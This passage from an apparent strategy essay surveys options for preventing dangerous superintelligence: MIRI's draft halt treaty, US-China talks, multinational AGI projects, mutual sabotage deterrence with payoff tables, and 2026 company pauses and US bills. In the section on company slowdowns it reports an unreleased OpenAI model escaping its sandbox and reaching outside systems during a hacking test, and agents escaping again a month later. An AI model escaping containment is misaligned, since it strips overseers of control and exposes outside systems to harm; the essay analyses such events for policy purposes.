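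Some readers of the strategy statement thought MIRI was too pessimistic about alignment. One argued that only 10 to 20 people had worked directly on the problem with original ideas, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the supposed carrier of light, before Einstein showed that they did not need it. This reader thought somebody might solve alignment within ten years. A defender of MIRI's position conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they did not expect alignment to come too late. Sudden progress is possible, but nobody can plan when it will happen, and a halt would also give people with unusual ideas more time.

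Carlsmith would rather use AIs to speed up alignment research than rely on a very long pause. Scher and colleagues raise much the same objections to this plan that Carlsmith himself considered. They call it an irresponsible gamble, but allow that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today. They also think the kind of defences Christiano hopes for would come too late against some attacks and never be good enough against others.

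The draft could also help governments abuse their power, since it would let them monitor computers and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without it, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. This comparison assumes that somebody aligns a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues do not expect. A stronger reply is that most people would barely notice the monitoring, because very few own more than 16 H100s. That would change if algorithms improved so much that inspectors had to check home computers, but Scher and colleagues think such inspections would be wrong.

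Scher and colleagues urge governments to act before developers train a model that is dangerous merely to run. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much by themselves to help create superintelligence. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK. A model that can do original research in cryptography may also be able to do AI research. If so, inspectors would have to check what people ask their models to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive controls, and that reliable verification might become impossible.

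### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

In May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presented the draft as an example of the agreement the world needs. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not a halt. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported.

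In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

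Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this a major achievement but also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

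Scher and colleagues had sketched six stages from 2025 to the safe creation of superintelligence. The first two include a joint declaration by the two leaders and secure channels between officials, both similar to what Trump and Xi have agreed to. They also include advance notice of large training runs, which is not in the announcements. Negotiations on limits would begin only in the third stage. If Christiano is right that there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, the governments are moving far too slowly.

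American chip controls could help or hinder a later agreement. Officials who enforce them learn to track chips, which inspectors would also have to do. But the controls give China another reason to build its own supply chain. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors would have to monitor a second set of factories in China, one of the two countries that most need to convince each other that they are complying.

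Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction should make them act. But leaders who accepted that figure might still race if they thought the other side would cheat or their own scientists would be more careful. Fear of AI makes an agreement more likely only if leaders also believe verification would work.

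### Whether a working halt is itself a pivotal act

If governments signed the agreement and it worked, a defender of Yudkowsky's first premise could reply that the agreement was itself a pivotal act, so the argument was right. One participant in an online discussion took this view, saying that pivotal acts do not have to be unilateral and that an ordinary moratorium would be one if it really helped.

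That view is reasonable if "pivotal act" is meant in the wide sense and the halt lasts until somebody solves alignment. But a halt is not a pivotal act in the narrow sense, because nobody uses an AGI and many governments act together. It may still involve a lot of force. Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, compares it to former rivals forming a defensive military coalition against an urgent threat to them all. Under the draft, a single member may attack a dangerous project on credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Such an attack could be as unilateral and violent as some of the acts Critch objects to, but the country could carry it out with weapons it already has.

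If a successful halt counts as a pivotal act, the first premise still holds, but different advice follows from it. "Somebody must perform a pivotal act" would no longer imply that a careful company should build an AGI first, or that anyone has to align an AGI before the danger can end. Governments could carry out the act with inspectors, laws and a register of chips. They could not easily allow both a halt and a pivotal act in the narrow sense, because a company preparing the latter would have to train the kind of system that the agreement bans. The halt would also become harder to verify as the company came closer to succeeding.

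The dilemma's remaining claim is that either something stops dangerous AGI projects everywhere or one of them eventually kills everyone. MIRI still believes this, but Christiano and others who hope the world can defend itself against some unaligned AIs do not. The draft agreement does not settle their dispute.

Enforcing the halt could also involve the narrow kind of pivotal act. The participant who counted moratoriums as pivotal acts doubted that one would last long enough with the tools governments have now, and suggested using limited AIs to strengthen computer security and the monitoring of chips. Another participant objected that enforcement tools of superhuman power would in practice be unilateral, because they would take most of the world's institutions by surprise. MIRI's draft relies instead on human inspectors at first, and later on monitoring devices built into the chips, which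 Scher and colleagues expect to take two to five years to develop. If these methods can keep the yearly risk low until people solve alignment, nobody needs an AGI to enforce the halt. Otherwise, the halt could still give governments several years to decide together whether to build one.

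## Coalitions of states and mutual deterrence

Governments that reject a halt could still keep any one company or country from deciding alone what to do with AGI. They could build it together, or threaten to wreck any project that might put one of them in charge of the rest. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument hardly mentions states, but readers had already asked him about them.

### Whether a pivotal act needs a government

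In an early online discussion, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether a team that melted the world's GPUs would have a major government or a coalition of governments behind it. The reader expected that, without such backing, the nearest authorities would arrest the team, seize its AGI and use it for something else.

Yudkowsky replied that he saw no realistic way for anyone to reach that position, even with an aligned AGI. He did not expect the laboratories' owners or their governments to knowingly approve any pivotal act. The closest he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. He thought this political problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it.

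The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough. Larger countries would want the AGI for themselves, and a small state that had just destroyed a lot of their property would be under enormous pressure. Another participant answered that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. Yudkowsky had also said that nanomachines able to melt GPUs could probably melt other things. But a team that relied on this would have to hold off the world's armies.

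A team backed by one powerful government would be safe from its own country's police, but rival governments would have a reason to attack before its AGI was ready. Each rival that joins makes the team safer and its plan less like one actor imposing its will on everyone else.

### Two plans for building AGI together

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single, heavily guarded facility that would do all the world's advanced AI research. Its staff would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and move on to stronger ones only after proving these safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The authors would put the facility on neutral ground, and also considered Singapore because it has good relations with both the United States and China. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

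Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) pays more attention to what the United States might accept. Its plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the organisation that governments founded to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. The precedent is limited because AGI might help one member dominate the others, and satellites could not.

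| | MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country may join | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, may buy in |
| Who builds the AI | Researchers in one secure facility, or possibly a few linked laboratories | One or more existing companies, under contract |
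| Who decides | Member states, with no stated voting rule | Member states, with votes in proportion to investment |
| Training limit elsewhere | About 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations without permission |
| Outsiders | No AI chips or equipment to make them | Benefits for those that stay under the limit, no AI-related trade for the rest |

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two thirds of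 the founders agreed.

These physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' separate consent and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought all of the 23% offered to later investors, and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have about 67.5% of the votes and could make major decisions alone.

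Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but it might also put the project far enough ahead to pause for a few months at a critical moment. The lead helps only if the members then agree to pause. Forethought calls the plan tentative and worries that the project could be slow, make poor decisions, or concentrate too much power.

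A joint project could also follow a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers making such a project a condition for lifting restrictions on AI. The project would still need rules for when to stop, and it could become more powerful than any single member. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the halt in force by refusing.

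### How a coalition would treat outsiders

Under Forethought's plan, countries outside the project would get cheap access to some of its AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a share in 10% of the equity if they stay under the training limit and do not attack the project's members. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among the countries and half by population. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

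Outsiders may not believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country far richer and stronger. The country's leaders, or their intentions, may also change. Patell and Guest think reassurance is hard if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. But a rival that is unsure may need only enough reassurance to decide against war, and perhaps only until it catches up.

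China is the most important country outside the proposed coalition. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group because it presumes that the US would refuse to include it, and leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist others afterwards. The Chinese government might see an American-led coalition as little different from a better-funded American project.

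If such a coalition keeps outsiders from building AGI by controlling the supply of chips, it is using economic pressure that states already have. If it used its own AGI to disable their data centres, nine governments would be carrying out a pivotal act instead of one company, and there would be very little difference between the two if one of the nine could order the attack alone.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

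Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, class even an international consortium as an attempt at monopoly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect any major power to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival might otherwise turn its lead into permanent dominance or lose control of a superintelligence. If every major power knows this, none has much reason to try for dominance.

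*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres or threaten other targets only if these failed. The paper argues that something like this is already the default, but recommends that governments make it safer by explaining what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals verify what they are doing.

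MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while a state practising MAIM attacks before its rival has finished building the AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents for such sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage their rivals' programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and none of the three involved two equals deterring each other.

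### The threat as a game

Suppose State A leads in AI and can either hold back or make a bid for dominance. If it makes a bid, State B sees it and can either sabotage it or do nothing. The payoffs below are only illustrative.

| What happens | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | 0 |
| A makes a bid and B does nothing | 50 | −100 |
| A makes a bid and B's sabotage works | −20 | 0 |
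| A makes a bid and B's sabotage fails | 50 | −100 |
| Sabotage leads to a major war | a further −500 | a further −500 |

If sabotage works 80% of the time and has a 5% chance of starting a war, B's expected payoff is −45 if it sabotages A's bid and −100 if it does nothing, so its threat is credible. A's expected payoff is −31 if it makes a bid and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back. If A can threaten B in the same way, neither makes a bid.

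The threat has to be frightening enough to stop A, but not so dangerous that B would never carry it out. The range of threats that meet both conditions depends on how well sabotage works.

| Chance that sabotage works | A holds back if the chance of war is | B would carry out the threat if the chance of war is |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | anything, even zero | below 16% |
| 50% | above 3% | below 10% |
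| 30% | above 5.8% | below 6% |
| 20% | above 7.2% | below 4% |

With these payoffs, deterrence fails whenever sabotage works less than about 29% of the time. Any risk of war high enough to stop A would also stop B.

A state that fears its own AI needs less deterrence from others. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the game above, if a bid carried that risk and catastrophe were more than about six times as bad as success was good, A would do better to hold back even without a threat. Roussel and colleagues find that states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause while the other gambles on catching up. In other cases, both would pause if each could trust the other to pause too.

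*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival can cause one anyway. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore does not make either state more careful. A credible threat of sabotage could change this, since a state could then wait without leaving the outcome to its rival.

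### When progress cannot be observed

We have assumed so far that B always knows when A makes a bid. With an 80% chance of successful sabotage and a 5% chance of war, A would do better to try in secret if it expected B to notice less than about 62% of the time.

B may also attack a harmless project. With the same figures, sabotage is worth the risk to B once it thinks the chance of a bid is above 31%. Suppose B initially puts that chance at 10%, and its spies detect 90% of real bids but also raise the alarm over 20% of ordinary projects. After an alarm, the chance that A is making a bid is one in three, so B attacks, and two thirds of such attacks would hit a country that was not making a bid.

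AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why such mistakes are likely. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, whose low cost surprised senior American officials. A large chip purchase, on the other hand, might be for an ordinary cloud service. If each side fears that the other will attack on a false alarm, each has a reason to attack first. The spying needed to prevent such mistakes can also help a country steal its rival's methods and catch up.

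States could try to make dangerous projects easier to recognise. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would mark military AI with watermarks or special hardware. This would prevent some false alarms, but a civilian laboratory could still build a superintelligence without making anything that looked like a weapon.

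### The main objections and the replies

Critics most often complain that MAIM lacks a clear red line, the point at which a state would attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two policy researchers, point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while AI improves in small steps and no single step justifies a war. Hendrycks proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that the step from there to superintelligence might be too fast to stop.

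Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put that step at months to years. They also think a vague red line can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But a vague line deters only if the state that draws it seems willing to act, and governments do not yet treat a large training run as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger.

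A second dispute is over what sabotage can achieve. MIRI thinks it would usually cause only delay, because developers can return to an earlier copy of a model, and cyberattacks or missiles would probably miss much of the hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild the data centres it lost. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects and kept building. These were only a handful of games, but in the tables above, deterrence fails when sabotage is unlikely to succeed. States would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of an AI project, which would carry a greater risk of war.

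Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects very vulnerable because they have weak security and depend on huge data centres and a few chip suppliers. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a simpler objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a country that ignores it risks only the same loss. In the game, A would then lose 20 points by holding back, the same as from successful sabotage. Without a risk of war, A would always make a bid. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the chance of war would have to exceed 2.8% to deter A. The objection is weaker if a state can hold back from superintelligence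 and keep its ordinary AI industry, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend.

Carrying out the threat could also be too dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds that the United States might mistake a conventional Chinese missile for a nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. MIRI considers part of this plan circular, because states need inspections to know when to attack but are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to attack.

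The argument assumes that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal or stop every missile. He expects nuclear powers to remain able to deter each other. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so they might start a war over an advantage that does not exist.

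Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will happen at about 25%, the product of three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. A commenter who considered milder forms of sabotage put the three estimates at 90%, 95% and 70%, which gives about 60%. The commenter expected a delay of a few years at most, with neither side agreeing to slow down.

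Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, propose alternatives that do not depend on keeping AI projects vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make American AI more resilient so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

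Christiano's demand that companies protect their models from theft creates the same conflict, because better security makes it harder for a rival to check whether a company has slowed down. Inspections could let the rival check this without leaving the models easy to steal.

### Coalitions and deterrence on the three tests

A coalition does not rely on one actor forcing the outcome with AGI if its members really share control and use ordinary means against outsiders. MAGIC would meet this condition in theory. Intelsat for AGI might not, because the United States could take most decisions alone and would host half of the data centres. Deterrence does better because no state needs an AGI to hack or bomb a data centre, and no single state is in charge. But a state that used a superior AI to disable every rival project would perform a pivotal act in the narrow sense, even if it called its policy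 deterrence.

Neither arrangement is certain to lower the yearly risk for long. A joint project removes the race among its members, but it still builds AGI and may fail to align it. If the project stops every outsider but has a 20% chance of building a fatal AGI itself, humanity's chance of survival is 80%, however good the voting rules are. Deterrence postpones the danger while it holds. If it had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Better algorithms would also make secret projects cheaper, as they would during a halt.

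Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary. They hope it will hold for some years and give rivals a reason to accept inspections, which could support a more stable agreement. MIRI would use the same kind of threat much earlier, to enforce a halt by keeping countries from making or concentrating the necessary chips.

Deterrence needs the least agreement to put into practice. Governments already spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks, so a crude version could begin without a treaty. The safer version needs the communication and inspections that rivals find hardest to accept. A coalition needs a treaty from the start, and the United States would have to give other countries a real veto over its most valuable technology. Forethought thinks the United States would be more likely to agree if its leaders came to expect superintelligence soon. But the same belief would give China more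 reason to sabotage a coalition it had not joined.

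## Slowdowns by AI companies and laws that bind them

An AI company can slow down without waiting for a treaty or coalition, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in the second half of 2026. These slowdowns partly test Yudkowsky's claim, in item 4 of his list, that joint restraint only postpones the deadline, because they show what a leading company is willing to stop and how much time that gains.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

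OpenAI paused first, in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment, and reached outside systems during a test of its hacking abilities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. It also moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause was to last two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

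In September, AI agents got out of a sandbox again. OpenAI had improved its security after an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but not enough, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It then permanently cut off its frontier models' internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

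Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The delay did not follow an accident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as the second part of a call for slower AI development. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model.

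One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a sham delay. Outsiders would find this hard to settle because a deliberate delay looks the same as an ordinary gap between training runs.

Each company stopped alone while its rivals kept working, so none of these cases shows all the leading companies holding back together, as item 4 supposes. The pauses still count against the simpler view that competition makes any restraint impossible. Anthropic's pause is better evidence than OpenAI's, because a company whose own system has just escaped has selfish reasons to stop. OpenAI's second pause also shows the weakness of leaving the decision to the company, since OpenAI had judged its security good enough and was wrong within about a month.

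### How much time a delay gains

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

A six-week delay would push back the date that matters by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve algorithms and run experiments, the chips can be used for other work, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever the staff discover in the meantime. Halting all research that makes AI more capable would gain much more time than halting one stage of training.

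Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right if the delay costs Anthropic sales of its next model without slowing its research much. In that case, the delay would mostly affect which companies earn the money, with little effect on when dangerous AI arrives.

Amodei also proposes that a company that trains a much more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models. He wants the law to require this, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The estimates below assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout.

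| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's, and the last is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The total delay can be longer than the waiting period because the company has to wait again after each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the total delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

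These results are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland warns that his figures are medians of wide ranges. He also generously assumed that the longer period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the extra "year or two" Amodei hoped for in his earlier essay.

### How close the followers are

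If the leading AI company stops completely and its competitors continue at the same speed, the world gains only the time its closest competitor needs to catch up. The time gained therefore depends on who else stops.

| Who stops | Who comes next | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | A few months at most |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 6 to 12 months |
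| All American and Chinese companies | Developers elsewhere | Perhaps a couple of years |

The leads in the first two rows come from Amodei, who adds that they are rarely longer. The third row is the estimate by Scher and colleagues. Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models is consistent with the second row. Both of Amodei's figures are well under the two years in item 4.

But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Chinese companies partly rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and they may also steal methods or whole models. If American models stopped improving, there would be less to copy. Suppose a Chinese company is nine months behind and would advance at half its present speed without new American models. It would then need 18 months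 to catch up. Nobody has measured how much speed it would lose, but the size of the gap could depend heavily on what the leading companies sell and how well they guard their models and methods.

A commenter on the announcement thought this was already happening. In their view, Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, Chinese companies had begun to fall behind, and the American companies therefore felt safer slowing down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants to extend the American lead with tighter chip controls and supports three bills to do so. Mowshowitz, who is usually much more critical of Anthropic's strategy, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

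The same commenter explained why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but won't stop alone. Suppose it believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic should stop first only if it thinks that doing so has at least a 57% chance of getting the others to stop too.

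Every company can reason this way, and each may believe that it is the careful one. A law that binds them all removes the problem within one country, because no company there falls behind the others by slowing down.

### What American law could add

Campaigners drew the same conclusion from the summer's accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

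Critch had hoped that demonstrations would persuade governments to regulate AI. The incidents at OpenAI seem to have helped persuade them by accident. By early December, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

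| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
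| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

When a control applies matters as much as how strong it is. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's August escape, which involved an unreleased model. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. CAISI, a government centre for AI standards, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

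The bill's sponsors announced an outline on 19 November, in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but the bill is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer. If it became law, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027, the limits on pace would begin in mid-2028. Christiano estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. If that yearly chance held steady, the chance within those 18 months would be about 46%.

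Earlier bills would have required less. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national rules partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. This requirement resembles part of MIRI's "off switch", though MIRI wanted a worldwide one.

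The companies' own position has moved too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He also wants the government to be able to block training inside a company, and states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

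California may do so first. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One of the new bills, SB 27, would take effect on 1 April 2027, more than a year before most of the SAFE AI Act could. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two main rules:

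- A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research and development.
- For a set period after the last change to a new model, the developer could not use it to automate that research.

The rules would cover developers that spent over $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could slow AI development meaningfully, but they advised one of its co-sponsors, so they are not neutral. The rules leave out smaller developers, which Yudkowsky expects to become dangerous as AI gets cheaper. The compute threshold is also ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

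Laws passed by Congress or California could turn a few months' delay by one company into a slowdown by every large American developer. But neither can inspect Chinese data centres, so the table of followers still applies to Chinese companies. After perhaps a year, or longer if those companies depend heavily on copying, the American government would have to reach an agreement with China, tighten its controls further, or let its companies speed up again.

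### Practice for a longer slowdown

A pause of a few weeks could still matter if it makes a longer one possible. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is useful partly because it gives the company practice. OpenAI's pauses also led to tighter security that remained after training resumed. If a government later orders a halt, companies that have already stopped and restarted large training runs will know how, and officials will find it harder to believe that stopping is impossible.

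The best preparation may be learning to measure a slowdown. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) recommends that outside groups start measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. He expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. In many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, he thinks only an aggressive slowdown within six to twelve months could prevent a catastrophe. Most of his proposed routes go through California law or the companies themselves, because he thinks Congress probably wouldn't act in time without a much worse accident.

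Lifland, Halstead and colleagues describe ways a government could enforce such a slowdown. The simplest is to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. A milder rule would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capabilities research as safety research, because rivals could read it. A government could also let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago.

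They would ideally replace these rules with a direct limit on risk, for example less than 1% existential risk per company per month. This limit is looser than it sounds. A company just under it would run a risk of about 11% a year, slightly more than the 10% used in earlier examples. Three such companies would together run a risk of about 30% a year if their risks were independent. The limit would also require far better measurements, since nobody now knows how to tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%.

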